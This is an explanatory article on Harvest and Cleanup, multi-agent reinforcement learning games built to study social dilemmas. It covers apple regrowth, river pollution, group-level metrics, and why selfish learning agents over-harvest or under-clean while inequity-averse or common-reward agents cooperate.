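# Harvest and Cleanup: social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how inequity-averse and prosocial agents learn to cooperate

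## Background: social dilemmas and agents that learn from reward

Harvest and Cleanup are two simple computer games in which a small group of artificial agents shares a supply of apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, but each agent earns more if the others do the cleaning. The agents learn by trial and error, and in the basic version of both games each learns only from the apples it eats.

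Both games are social dilemmas, situations in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Game theorists usually study such situations with a table of payoffs for a single choice. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built these games because such a table leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard in practice. Participants have to learn how to cooperate and when to do it, and then keep it up.

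### Social dilemmas

The best-known payoff table is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means to act selfishly. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
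|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

Dilemmas among larger groups come in two broad types. In a commons dilemma, individuals are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues explain in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) that whoever takes a unit keeps all of it, while the whole community shares the damage to the stock. Suppose that picking one apple today costs a group of five people two apples later on. Each person's share of the loss is 0.4 of an apple, so the picker gains 0.6 of an apple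 overall, while the group loses one. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this pattern famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities have avoided this tragedy by working out their own rules for sharing fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems.

In a public goods dilemma, such as the yearly upkeep of an irrigation channel, individuals must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone can use. The temptation is to free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit without contributing. Cooperating in Harvest, a commons dilemma, means holding back from harvesting, while cooperating in Cleanup, a public goods dilemma, means doing work that earns no direct reward.

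In a payoff table, cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues list several ways in which real dilemmas differ. They unfold over time, and "cooperative" describes a whole course of behaviour. A fisher, for example, shows restraint through a season of decisions about where to go and when to stop. Cooperation also comes in degrees. People can often see what others are starting to do and respond to it, but they rarely see everything that matters.

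### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or agent, by rewarding what it does instead of showing it what to do. At every step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. In Harvest and Cleanup the observation is a small image of the agent's surroundings. The actions are moving, turning and firing a beam, and each apple gives a reward of 1. One complete play of the game is an episode, and in Harvest it lasts 1,000 steps.

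The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these studies a neural network computes the policy, and at first the agent acts more or less at random. Training then adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

Agents do not simply go for the largest immediate reward. They learn to maximize the total over time, with later rewards counting for less:

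V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over chance events, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. If an action causes harm only much later in the episode, that harm barely counts when the agent chooses the action. The agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a later reward or loss, a problem called temporal credit assignment.

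Different studies use different learning algorithms. Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-networks, as did Perolat and colleagues. These networks estimate the future reward from each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Cleanup, used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward, and makes an action more likely when its results beat that estimate.

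The standard mathematical model for several agents in one world is a partially observable Markov game. It has the following parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, such as the positions of all agents and apples
- a set of actions for each of the N players
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all players together
- a reward function for each player, which can also depend on what everyone does
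- an observation function, which gives each player a limited view of the state.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the players' actions. "Partially observable" means that no player sees the whole state. In the 2018 games, each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares, so an agent deep in the orchard may not see the river.

Most agents in this literature are independent learners. Each one learns from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This keeps training simple, but it makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that it changes as the other agents learn. For example, an agent in Cleanup might discover early in training that waiting in the orchard earns a lot of reward, because the other agents are still wandering around and sometimes clean the river by accident. Once the others also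 learn to wait in the orchard, the river fills with waste and waiting earns nothing. The agent's past experience no longer predicts its reward, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

Leibo and colleagues describe independent learning as a form of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about how the others are learning. They accept this limitation on purpose, since they wanted to find out what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given learning rule, not to design the best possible rule. Methods that model the other learners exist, but they are suited to a somewhat different question.

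### How the games came about

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a social dilemma that unfolds over many steps, in which agents learn cooperation and defection as patterns of behaviour. They studied two games, each with two players. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can use a beam to temporarily remove a rival from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture gives a larger reward if both wolves are nearby.

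The researchers then reduced each game to a payoff table by having trained cooperators and defectors play each other. Both games could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the learning agents behaved quite differently in the two. With larger neural networks, agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger network helps with the harder skill, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack. The payoff tables don't show this difference, which is probably the best argument for studying dilemmas as games that agents must learn. Less intuitively, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games.

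Later the same year, Perolat and colleagues studied larger groups with their twelve-agent "commons game", the direct predecessor of Harvest. It resembles laboratory experiments by Marco Janssen, Ostrom and others, in which people steered figures around a screen to collect a resource that could run out. Some participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps, arguing that punishment within the game is more realistic than punishment that only changes the score.

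Hughes and colleagues returned to fines in 2018. Their version of the commons game is known as Harvest, and they added Cleanup as its public goods counterpart. Both games have five agents, and an agent that hits another with the fining beam loses 1 unit of reward while the target loses 50. The researchers class both games as intertemporal social dilemmas, meaning that defection benefits the defector immediately and harms the group later. They wanted to test whether agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards would cooperate where ordinary agents do not.

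### Versions in use

Several versions of the games now exist under the same or similar names. Eugene Vinitsky, Natasha Jaques and colleagues published an open re-implementation in 2019 because DeepMind had not released its own code. According to the re-implementation's documentation, researchers should now use Melting Pot instead.

Melting Pot is DeepMind's public collection of multi-agent games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners, in games for two to sixteen players. According to PyTorch's documentation, the collection has grown to over 50 games and over 256 test scenarios. It includes Clean Up (here two words) and several maps of Commons Harvest, some open and some divided by walls. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval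 and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which uses Melting Pot for its experiments, describes Clean Up as a seven-player game in which a hit removes the target for 50 steps.

The most recent suite is SocialJax, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it by rewriting nine games, most of them derived from Melting Pot, so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. They report that training runs at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot. These experiments need a great many steps, so slow software limits how often researchers can repeat them.

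Individual studies also make their own changes. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a ten-agent version of Cleanup in which an agent loses 1 reward each time it uses the cleaning beam. In the 2018 original, cleaning takes time but carries no reward penalty.

| Version | Group size | Notable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, commons game | 12 | A hit removes the target for 25 steps; apples regrow with a chance of up to 0.1 per step |
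| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest and Cleanup | 5 | A hit costs the target 50; Harvest apples regrow with a chance of up to 0.05; the Cleanup river starts too dirty for any apples |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, both games | 2 by default, 5 in several examples | Open reconstruction of the DeepMind games |
| Melting Pot, Clean Up | 7 | A hit removes the target for 50 steps |
| Guo and colleagues, SocialJax | 7 in the Clean Up code example | Harvest apples regrow with a chance of up to 0.025; the Clean Up river stays clean for the first 50 steps |
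| Gallego, Cleanup | 10 | Cleaning costs 1; a hit costs the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps |

Returns from different versions of a game are not comparable. If the group in one paper collects twice as many apples as the group in another, it may be more cooperative, or it may just have more members or faster-growing apples. It is more useful to compare different agents in the same version, scored in the same way.

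### Measuring how a group does

Total reward is a reasonable measure of success for a single agent, but it can mislead in a social dilemma, because agents may get better at picking apples and still end up with fewer once the supply runs out. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed measures for the whole group, which Hughes and colleagues adapted. All but one of the measures below are calculated from the rewards that agents collect over an episode. Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps.

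Collective return is the reward of all agents taken together:

U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T, averaged over episodes

Papers differ in how they report collective return. Hughes and colleagues describe it as both a sum and an average over players, but their formula gives a rate per step. If five agents collect 200 apples each in 1,000 steps, the sum is 1,000, the average is 200 and the rate per step is 1, so it helps to check which measure a graph shows before interpreting its numbers.

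Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. For three agents with returns of 10, 20 and 30, the gaps are 10, 10 and 20, which add up to 40, or 80 when counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, so equality is 1 − 80/360, or about 0.78.

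Equal returns give a score of 1. If one agent takes everything, the score is 1/N, which is 0.33 for three agents but 0.1 for ten, so equality scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable either. Fines can also push some returns below zero, and the formula can then give scores outside the usual range. For example, returns of 30, 10 and −30 give a score of −3.

A group can also score high on equality while doing badly. Gallego, whose agents follow programs written by a language model, reports a case in Cleanup where every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the collective return was −2.87 per step.

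Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, averaged over episodes

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. If agents pick apples at an even pace throughout a 1,000-step episode, the score is about 500. If they strip the orchard at an even pace in the first 200 steps, the score is about 100. The measure depends on when agents eat, not how much, so readers also need the collective return to interpret it.

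Contribution applies only to Cleanup. It is the number of squares of waste that the agents remove, added up over the group:

P = Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the number that agent i cleans. The total does not reveal whether everyone took a turn or one agent did all the work. Perolat and colleagues use the same letter P for a different measure, peace, which is the average number of agents in play and not serving a time-out. SocialJax has its own measures of cooperation. It counts cleaned river squares in Clean Up, much as the 2018 study did, but in Harvest it counts the apples still on the map. Guo and colleagues point out a weakness of that second count: it stays high when agents are so reluctant to pick apples that they hardly eat at all.

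## Harvest and over-harvesting

### Rules and regrowth

In the 2018 version of Harvest, five agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps. An agent picks an apple, for a reward of 1, by walking onto its square. Each agent's 15 by 15 view does not show how many apples are left on the rest of the map. How quickly an apple grows back depends on how many unpicked apples are nearby.

Hughes and colleagues count the apples within distance 2 of the empty spot, where distance means squares sideways plus squares up or down. This covers the 12 nearest squares. If no apples stand there, nothing grows back. With one apple the chance is 0.005 per step, with two it is 0.02, and with three or more it is 0.05. Dividing 1 by the chance gives the average wait, provided the number of neighbouring apples stays the same. Other versions work the same way with different numbers:

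| Apples within distance 2 | 2017 commons game | 2018 Harvest | Melting Pot and SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | never |
| 1 | 0.01 (100 steps) | 0.005 (200 steps) | 0.001 (1,000 steps) |
| 2 | 0.01 (100 steps) | 0.02 (50 steps) | 0.005 (200 steps) |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 (20 steps) | 0.05 (20 steps) | 0.025 (40 steps) |
| 5 or more | 0.1 (10 steps) | 0.05 (20 steps) | 0.025 (40 steps) |

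Apples regrow most slowly in the Melting Pot and SocialJax versions, where a spot with one neighbouring apple takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow its apple. That is as long as an episode of the 2018 game.

Economists describe a resource like this in terms of stock and flow. The stock is the number of apples standing, and the flow is the number of new apples that grow. A small example shows how one depends on the other. Imagine an isolated patch of five apple sites in the shape of a plus sign, so that every site is within distance 2 of the other four. With the 2018 numbers, the patch behaves as follows:

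| Apples standing | Empty sites | Chance per empty site | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The patch regrows fastest when three apples are left, at about one new apple every 10 steps. A full patch grows nothing because it has no room for new apples. Good harvesting therefore means picking the patch down to three apples, then taking one each time a new one grows. An agent that does this for a whole episode collects about 100 apples from the patch, while an agent that strips it at the start collects five.

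In the 2018 map, apples form regions joined by a few linking apples. Hughes and colleagues note that a sustainable group has to pick mainly from the dense regions and leave the linking apples alone. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a later variant, HarvestPatch, with clearly separate patches. Once agents empty a patch, no apples regrow there for the rest of the episode, however many remain elsewhere. The paper calls the last apple in a patch an "endangered apple".

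### The last apple in a patch

The decision about an endangered apple contains most of what makes Harvest difficult. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. It uses the plus-shaped patch and the 2018 regrowth chances, and assumes that:

- one apple is left in the patch and 500 steps remain in the episode
- the agent can pick new apples as soon as they grow, and gives up nothing elsewhere by waiting
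- the discount factor is 0.99, as in the 2017 experiments.

If the agent eats the apple, it gets a reward of 1 and the patch is dead.

Suppose instead that the agent is alone and leaves the apple. Each of the four empty sites has a 0.005 chance of regrowth per step, so a second apple appears after about 50 steps. A third follows about 17 steps later. From then on the patch yields an apple every 10 steps, which gives about 43 apples in the time remaining. The agent can also eat the three standing apples just before the episode ends, for a total of about 46. Most of these apples arrive late, so discounting reduces the plan's present value to about 5.6 apples, but a lone harvester should still clearly wait.

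Now suppose five agents share the patch. If they all wait and then split the harvest equally, waiting is worth 5.6 ÷ 5, or about 1.1 apples, to each agent. That is barely more than the 1 apple an agent gets by eating the last one immediately.

Leaving the last apple is worth even less if the other four agents do not wait. If each rival passes the patch on 2% of steps and eats whatever it finds, together they take the last apple with a chance of about 0.08 per step, while a second apple grows with a chance of only 0.02. The second apple grows before a rival eats the last one in about one case in five. Even then, five agents compete for two apples, so each can expect 0.4 of an apple. Leaving the apple is therefore worth about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of an apple.

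| Situation | Eat the last apple now | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without discounting | 1 | about 46 |
| Alone, with discounting | 1 | about 5.6 |
| Five agents, all waiting and sharing equally | 1 | about 1.1 each |
| Five agents, four of them eating on sight | 1 | about 0.08 |

The last figure depends heavily on how often rivals pass by, and waiting could still be the better choice on a nearly empty map, but the general pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives the same reasoning in words. A lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple except near the end of the episode, but when other agents are present, it has a reason to take the apple before they do.

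### Collapse and recovery in the 2017 experiments

Perolat and colleagues first checked that their agents could learn to harvest sustainably. They trained a single deep Q-network agent on a small map, and it learned to follow a path close to the best possible one, picking apples without exhausting the supply. The learning method can therefore handle delayed regrowth, at least when one agent bears all the consequences.

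Twelve selfish agents then trained together on a large open map. Each agent could see 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and had the 25-step time-out beam. The group went through three phases.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents at first moved at random and ate the apples they came across, then gradually learned to head for areas where apples were denser. Firing the beam brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped using it. The group's total harvest was already close to the highest it would reach. The apples survived only because the agents were still bad at picking them. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "naïvety".

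The stock then collapsed because the agents had become so efficient at picking apples that the apples had no time to grow back. By around step 500, the map was empty. Every agent was worse off at the lowest point, when the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned that removing a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They gradually learned to fire it when apples were more plentiful too. Conflict spread, but the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted through the whole episode.

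The evidence suggests that this recovery happens because time-outs keep agents out of play, rather than because agents learn to hold back. An agent in a time-out cannot eat, so frequent hits reduce the number of agents harvesting at any moment. For example, if each of the twelve agents is hit after an average of 50 steps in play, it spends 25 of every 75 steps out of the game, and only about eight agents are on the map at a time. Those eight can pick as greedily as before with less risk of stripping the map.

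Perolat and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents then exhausted the apples much earlier, often before the episode ended. If they had learned to leave endangered apples alone, the supply should have lasted without the beam as well.

Even after it recovered, the group earned less than it could have. Late in training, the researchers mixed agents that used the beam with agents that did not, in different proportions, and plotted the results on a Schelling diagram, a graph also used to test whether a game is a social dilemma. An agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group earned most when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. Selfish learning therefore led to more conflict than was good for the group.

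Selfish agents may not always make even this partial recovery. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained ten selfish deep Q-network agents in a re-creation of Harvest with a time-out beam, as a baseline for a study of reputation. Over ten runs, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The selfish agents came to eat apples earlier, at about step 260 on average, down from about step 480. Agents that were also rewarded for a good reputation earned more than 110 each in the same game, so the orchard could support far more than the selfish agents took. The map and group size differ from those used in 2017, and it is not clear which difference prevented a recovery.

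### Walls and territory

If removing rivals relieves pressure on the apples, an agent that could permanently keep rivals out of an area would have the apples there to itself. It would then face the same decision as a lone harvester, which does better by leaving the last apple.

Perolat and colleagues gave only one of the twelve agents the beam. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than any other agent. The other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

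In another experiment all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers changed the walls. They compared four maps:

- regions with a single entrance each
- regions with a single entrance each, where one region had apples closer together and therefore faster regrowth
- regions with several entrances
- no internal walls.

Rewards were much more unequal on the maps with single entrances, because a single agent could guard the entrance. The first agent to learn this could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one richer region. Perolat and colleagues found no such advantage for early learners on the other two maps.

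Territory therefore made harvesting more sustainable inside the guarded area but rewards less equal across the group. Counting the remaining apples would show only the first effect. Perolat and colleagues compare this behavior to lobster fisheries where fishers hold territories, and to laboratory games in which participants divided up the resource without being told to. People in those cases could also talk and agree on boundaries, while the agents had only the beam.

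### Time-outs and fines

The 2018 version of Harvest replaces the time-out with a fine, and the target stays in the game. When a shot hits, the target loses 50 reward and the agent that fired loses 1, but neither loses anything when it misses.

A beam that imposes a time-out protects the orchard directly, because the target stops eating for 25 steps. A beam that imposes a fine leaves the same number of agents in the orchard, so it can help only by changing their behaviour. This works only if agents fire at over-harvesters often enough for the targets to learn to avoid whatever provoked the fine.

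A selfish agent has less reason to fine another agent than to give it a time-out. A time-out immediately removes a competitor for nearby apples, while a fine reduces the agent's own reward by 1 and brings no immediate benefit. Hughes and colleagues found that selfish agents did not reach a good outcome in this version, but agents that also disliked getting less reward than others fined them enough to protect the apple supply.

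Melting Pot uses time-outs, as the 2017 game did, but the 2018 game does not. Results about "punishment in Harvest" therefore need to be interpreted with the version in mind. In the versions with time-outs, a recovery may be due to fewer agents being in play, which can't be the explanation in the 2018 game.

### The current baseline

SocialJax provides the most recent standard comparison. Guo and colleagues trained groups of seven agents on three Harvest maps with independent PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. In one condition, each agent learned from its own apples, and in the other, all agents received a common reward based on what the whole group collected. The figures below are average returns, with the standard deviation after ±.

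| Map | Layout | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No internal walls | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 |
| Closed | Two rooms, each with one entrance | 71 ± 1 | 338 ± 29 |
| Partnership | Two rooms, each with two entrances | 69 ± 0 | 342 ± 17 |

On the open map, selfish agents earned less than a sixth of what agents with a common reward earned. They also left about one apple standing, compared with about 24 under the common reward. The variation between selfish runs was close to zero, which suggests that they collapse in much the same way each time. (Wu's early peak of 67 is an unrelated figure from a different version.)

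The three maps test different ways of protecting the apples. On the open map, no agent can keep others out of an area, so every agent has to leave some apples in each patch. Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent among cooperative ones could do severe damage there, because it tended to eat the last apple in patch after patch.

On the closed map, one agent can defend a room by standing near its entrance and firing at intruders. The walls also slow down an agent that over-harvests, because after emptying one room it has to find the entrance to the other. It took more than one selfish agent to severely harm the rest of the group. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to trust each other to guard one entrance each and to harvest sustainably inside.

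Agents do not necessarily learn to defend a doorway, even when they could. Selfish agents did only slightly better on the closed map (71 compared with 67), although the 2017 results might lead one to expect a noticeable improvement. Guo and colleagues trained some groups with one neural network shared by all agents, but this is probably not the explanation. Sharing a network could prevent one agent from specializing as a guard, but they report almost identical learning curves when each agent had its own network. Slower regrowth may be part of the explanation, since an agent has to defend a depleted room for a long time before it benefits.

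The maps also matter for agents that are not selfish. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the original collection and tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained on the group's average reward did worse than selfish agents across the whole collection, but they did best on the open and partnership maps. The paper does not list the closed map among the games where they did best. This fits the idea that concern for others matters most where one agent cannot secure a private supply, but the researchers tested only a few learning algorithms and had not tuned them carefully.

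### Why selfish agents over-harvest

Over-harvesting has several causes, and the experiments separate them only in part.

As in any commons dilemma, an agent that eats an apple shares the resulting loss of future apples with the others. If the agents share equally, each bears half of the loss in a group of two and only a seventh in a group of seven. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) examined how group size affects the harvest in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. They trained one agent, then added others one at a time up to seven, with 9,000 episodes at each stage. The single agent achieved a higher total than any of the groups. Groups of two to four agents maintained the apples in all five repetitions, but with five or more agents the harvest collapsed.

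These agents had already harvested sustainably, alone or in small groups, but stopped when the group grew. The collapse was therefore not simply a failure to discover sustainable harvesting. Willis and colleagues attribute it to each agent bearing a smaller share of the damage. That is probably part of the explanation, but the map stayed the same size, so each additional agent also increased the pressure on the apples. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributed.

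The harm also comes late. In the plus-shaped patch, discounting reduced the value of waiting from about 46 apples to 5.6. But delay alone cannot explain over-harvesting, because the single agents in the 2017 and 2025 experiments faced the same kind of delay and still learned to wait. Delay leads to over-harvesting when the gain from waiting is also shared. A lone agent has ample reason to wait for a gain worth 5.6 apples, but an agent that gets only a fifth of that gain has little reason to wait.

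Perolat and colleagues point out that even an agent that understood the problem could not prevent the collapse by holding back while its rivals kept harvesting. It would lose the apples it left and still suffer from the empty orchard. This differs from simple greed, since an agent might be willing to wait if it could count on the others. In SocialJax, agents do earn more by cooperating when all the others cooperate.

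The common-reward condition removes both of these problems with other agents. Each agent's reward now includes the whole loss to the group and is the same whether the agent or a rival eats an apple. The return on the open map rises from 67 to 420, even though regrowth is just as slow and the group just as large. Conflicting incentives therefore account for most of the gap on that map, though the comparison does not show whether the shared loss or the race against rivals matters more.

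Agents must also learn to abstain, which is hard to learn by trial and error. Eating an apple produces an immediate reward, so an agent quickly learns to do it again. According to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, the benefit of leaving an apple appears only after a period of regrowth, and only if every other player abstains too.

Random exploration rarely makes an agent leave a nearby apple uneaten for many steps in a row. In the 2017 experiments, agents took a random action on one step in ten by the end of training. An agent that normally eats any apple next to it would hold off only when a random action replaced its usual one. The chance of this happening five times in a row is less than 1 in 100,000, and the last apple in the plus-shaped patch must be left for about 50 steps before another grows beside it.

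The agents experienced a full orchard early in training, when they were still moving at random. But they had not chosen to leave the apples, so there was no habit of restraint for training to reinforce. Instead, it reinforced moving towards apples and eating them.

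## Cleanup and under-cleaning

### The river and the orchard

The Cleanup map has an orchard on one side and a river on the other. The 2018 version has the same group size, episode length, apple reward and fines as Harvest, but each agent also has a beam that removes waste from the river. Cleaning earns no reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) points out that the beam has a short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean.

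Unlike in Harvest, every empty spot in the orchard has the same chance of growing an apple, and that chance depends on how dirty the river is. At each step, waste has a 0.5 chance of appearing on one more square of the river, until it covers 40% of the river. No apples grow while the river is that dirty. Hughes and colleagues start every episode just past that point, so agents can't eat until at least one of them has cleaned the river.

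### How waste slows apple growth

The supplement to the 2018 paper gives the chance of an apple growing as 0.125x, where x is the "saturation" of the river. Taken literally, this would mean a dirtier river grows more apples, which contradicts the paper's main text, where growth falls steadily as waste builds up.

An open implementation settles the direction. *Clean Up*, the documentation of an independent port of the Melting Pot version, lists a maximum growth rate of 0.05, a depletion threshold of 0.4 and a restoration threshold of 0. Guo and colleagues give the formula that combines these three settings. If d is the share of the river under waste, the chance per step that an apple grows on an empty spot is:

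P = 0.05 × (1 − d / 0.4), for d between 0 and 0.4

The chance is 0.05 when the river is clean, 0.025 when waste covers 20% of it, and zero at 40%.

The same formula can be written as 0.125 × (0.4 − d), so the figure in the 2018 supplement is right if x is how far the waste is below the 40% limit rather than the amount of waste. This is an inference from later versions of the game, not from DeepMind's original code, but the coefficients match exactly. The SocialJax paper is similarly misleading because it describes the depletion threshold as the lower end of the pollution range, which would again mean that waste helps apples grow.

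### Keeping the river clean

Waste arrives at an average of one square every two steps. To keep the river from getting dirtier, the group has to clear waste at the same rate, or about 500 squares over an episode, whether the river is nearly clean or nearly saturated.

A group that clears less than this gradually loses its progress. Suppose it clears 0.4 squares per step, which is 80% of the required rate, and starts with the waste 20 squares below the limit. The waste grows by 0.1 squares per step, so after 200 steps the river is saturated again and almost no apples grow.

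This example, whose sizes are not taken from any published map, shows how cleaning affects apple growth. The river has 100 squares and the orchard has 40 apple spots. Agents eat each apple as soon as it grows, so nearly all the spots are empty.

| Waste squares | Chance per empty spot | Apples per step, whole orchard |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0375 | 1.5 |
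| 0 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

Suppose two of five agents clean full time and hold the waste at 20 squares, while the other three stay in the orchard. Each harvester eats a third of an apple per step, or about 333 apples in 1,000 steps. The cleaners earn no reward, although their work makes this harvest possible.

The number of cleaners a group needs depends on the map and on their skill. In the port of the Melting Pot version, the cleaning beam reaches three squares ahead and one square to either side, with a short pause between shots. A single shot can probably remove several squares of waste when the waste is dense. When the river is less polluted, the waste is further apart and the agent spends more time walking. Guo and colleagues found that apples grew only with at least three cleaners. In the 2018 experiments, the successful groups consisted of five agents with a built-in dislike of being ahead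 of others, and two of the five did most of the cleaning.

A group can also clean too much. Gallego (2026) explains in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that total reward in a ten-agent version is highest with an intermediate number of cleaners. If too few agents clean, pollution stops apples from growing, but if too many do, cleaning loses more reward than it gains, partly because each use of the beam carries a reward penalty of 1 in that version. A group can over-clean even without this penalty, since an agent at the river leaves ripe apples uneaten.

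### The start-up problem and the free-rider problem

Under-cleaning can happen in two ways, which *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes as problems of collective action. The start-up problem comes at the beginning, when few others are contributing and anyone who does is likely to waste their effort. The free-rider problem comes later, once enough others are contributing.

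The researchers studied both in a different game, Allelopathic Harvest, in which 24 agents eat berries of several colours. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour. Everyone would eat more if all the berries were the same colour, but planting takes time away from eating. An agent gets a reward of 2 for each berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

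Köster and colleagues separated the two problems by changing the starting colours and the agents' tastes:

| Berries at the start | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All one colour | All the same | Highest harvest |
| All one colour | Four equal groups with different favourites | Highest harvest, unequally rewarding |
| Five colours in equal numbers | All the same | Lower harvest: free-rider problem |
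| Five colours in equal numbers | Four equal groups with different favourites | Lowest harvest: both problems |

When all the agents had the same favourite colour, they stopped replanting once about 58% of the berries shared a colour. More replanting would have benefited every agent, but each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. When four groups had different favourites, they often replanted over one another's work, and no colour became much more common than the others.

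A further experiment varied the size of the largest group. Its members contributed almost nothing towards a common colour when the group was below a certain size. In larger groups, contributions could rise quickly, although some runs still failed. This is a critical mass effect, in which contributing becomes worthwhile only once enough others are likely to do the same.

Agents in Cleanup don't have competing preferences, since they all benefit from the same clean river, so the start-up problem there has a different cause. The comparison is still useful because a lone contributor faces much the same situation in both games.

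### Why cleaning may never start

Cleaning a single square of a saturated river achieves very little. If the river in the example above has exactly 40 waste squares and an agent removes one, each empty spot has a 0.00125 chance of growing an apple per step, and the whole orchard grows 0.05 apples per step. New waste fills the gap after two steps on average, so the cleaned square produces about 0.1 apples. In a group of five, the cleaner has at best about a one in five chance of eating each apple, which means it would have to clean around 50 squares for each apple it ate.

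Cleaning one square of the river is worth much more if other agents are already removing waste as fast as it appears, because the river then stays one square cleaner for the rest of the episode. With 500 steps left, this adds 25 apples to the group's harvest instead of 0.1. An agent that tries cleaning alone therefore learns almost nothing about how valuable cleaning would be if others joined in.

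The agent also has to connect cleaning with a reward that comes later and in a different place. It has to walk to the river, face the waste, fire the beam, return to the orchard and find an apple. If it never completes this sequence, training has nothing to reinforce. Köster and colleagues compare this kind of discovery to teaching a pigeon to bowl by withholding food until it happens to bowl.

SocialJax also found that agents trained on individual rewards clean far too little. In Clean Up, their average return was 0 ± 0, while agents with a common reward earned 970 ± 90 on the same map with the same learning algorithm. The agents with individual rewards did clean occasionally, but only about 9 river squares, compared with about 110 under the common reward.

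Guo and colleagues write that the river in SocialJax is uncontaminated for the first 50 steps. This is hard to reconcile with a return of zero, because apples should then grow at once and even selfish agents should eat some. *Clean Up* describes a map that already contains dirt at the start, with no new dirt appearing for the first 50 steps. If SocialJax works the same way, the river could be too dirty for apples to grow from the start, which would explain the zero return.

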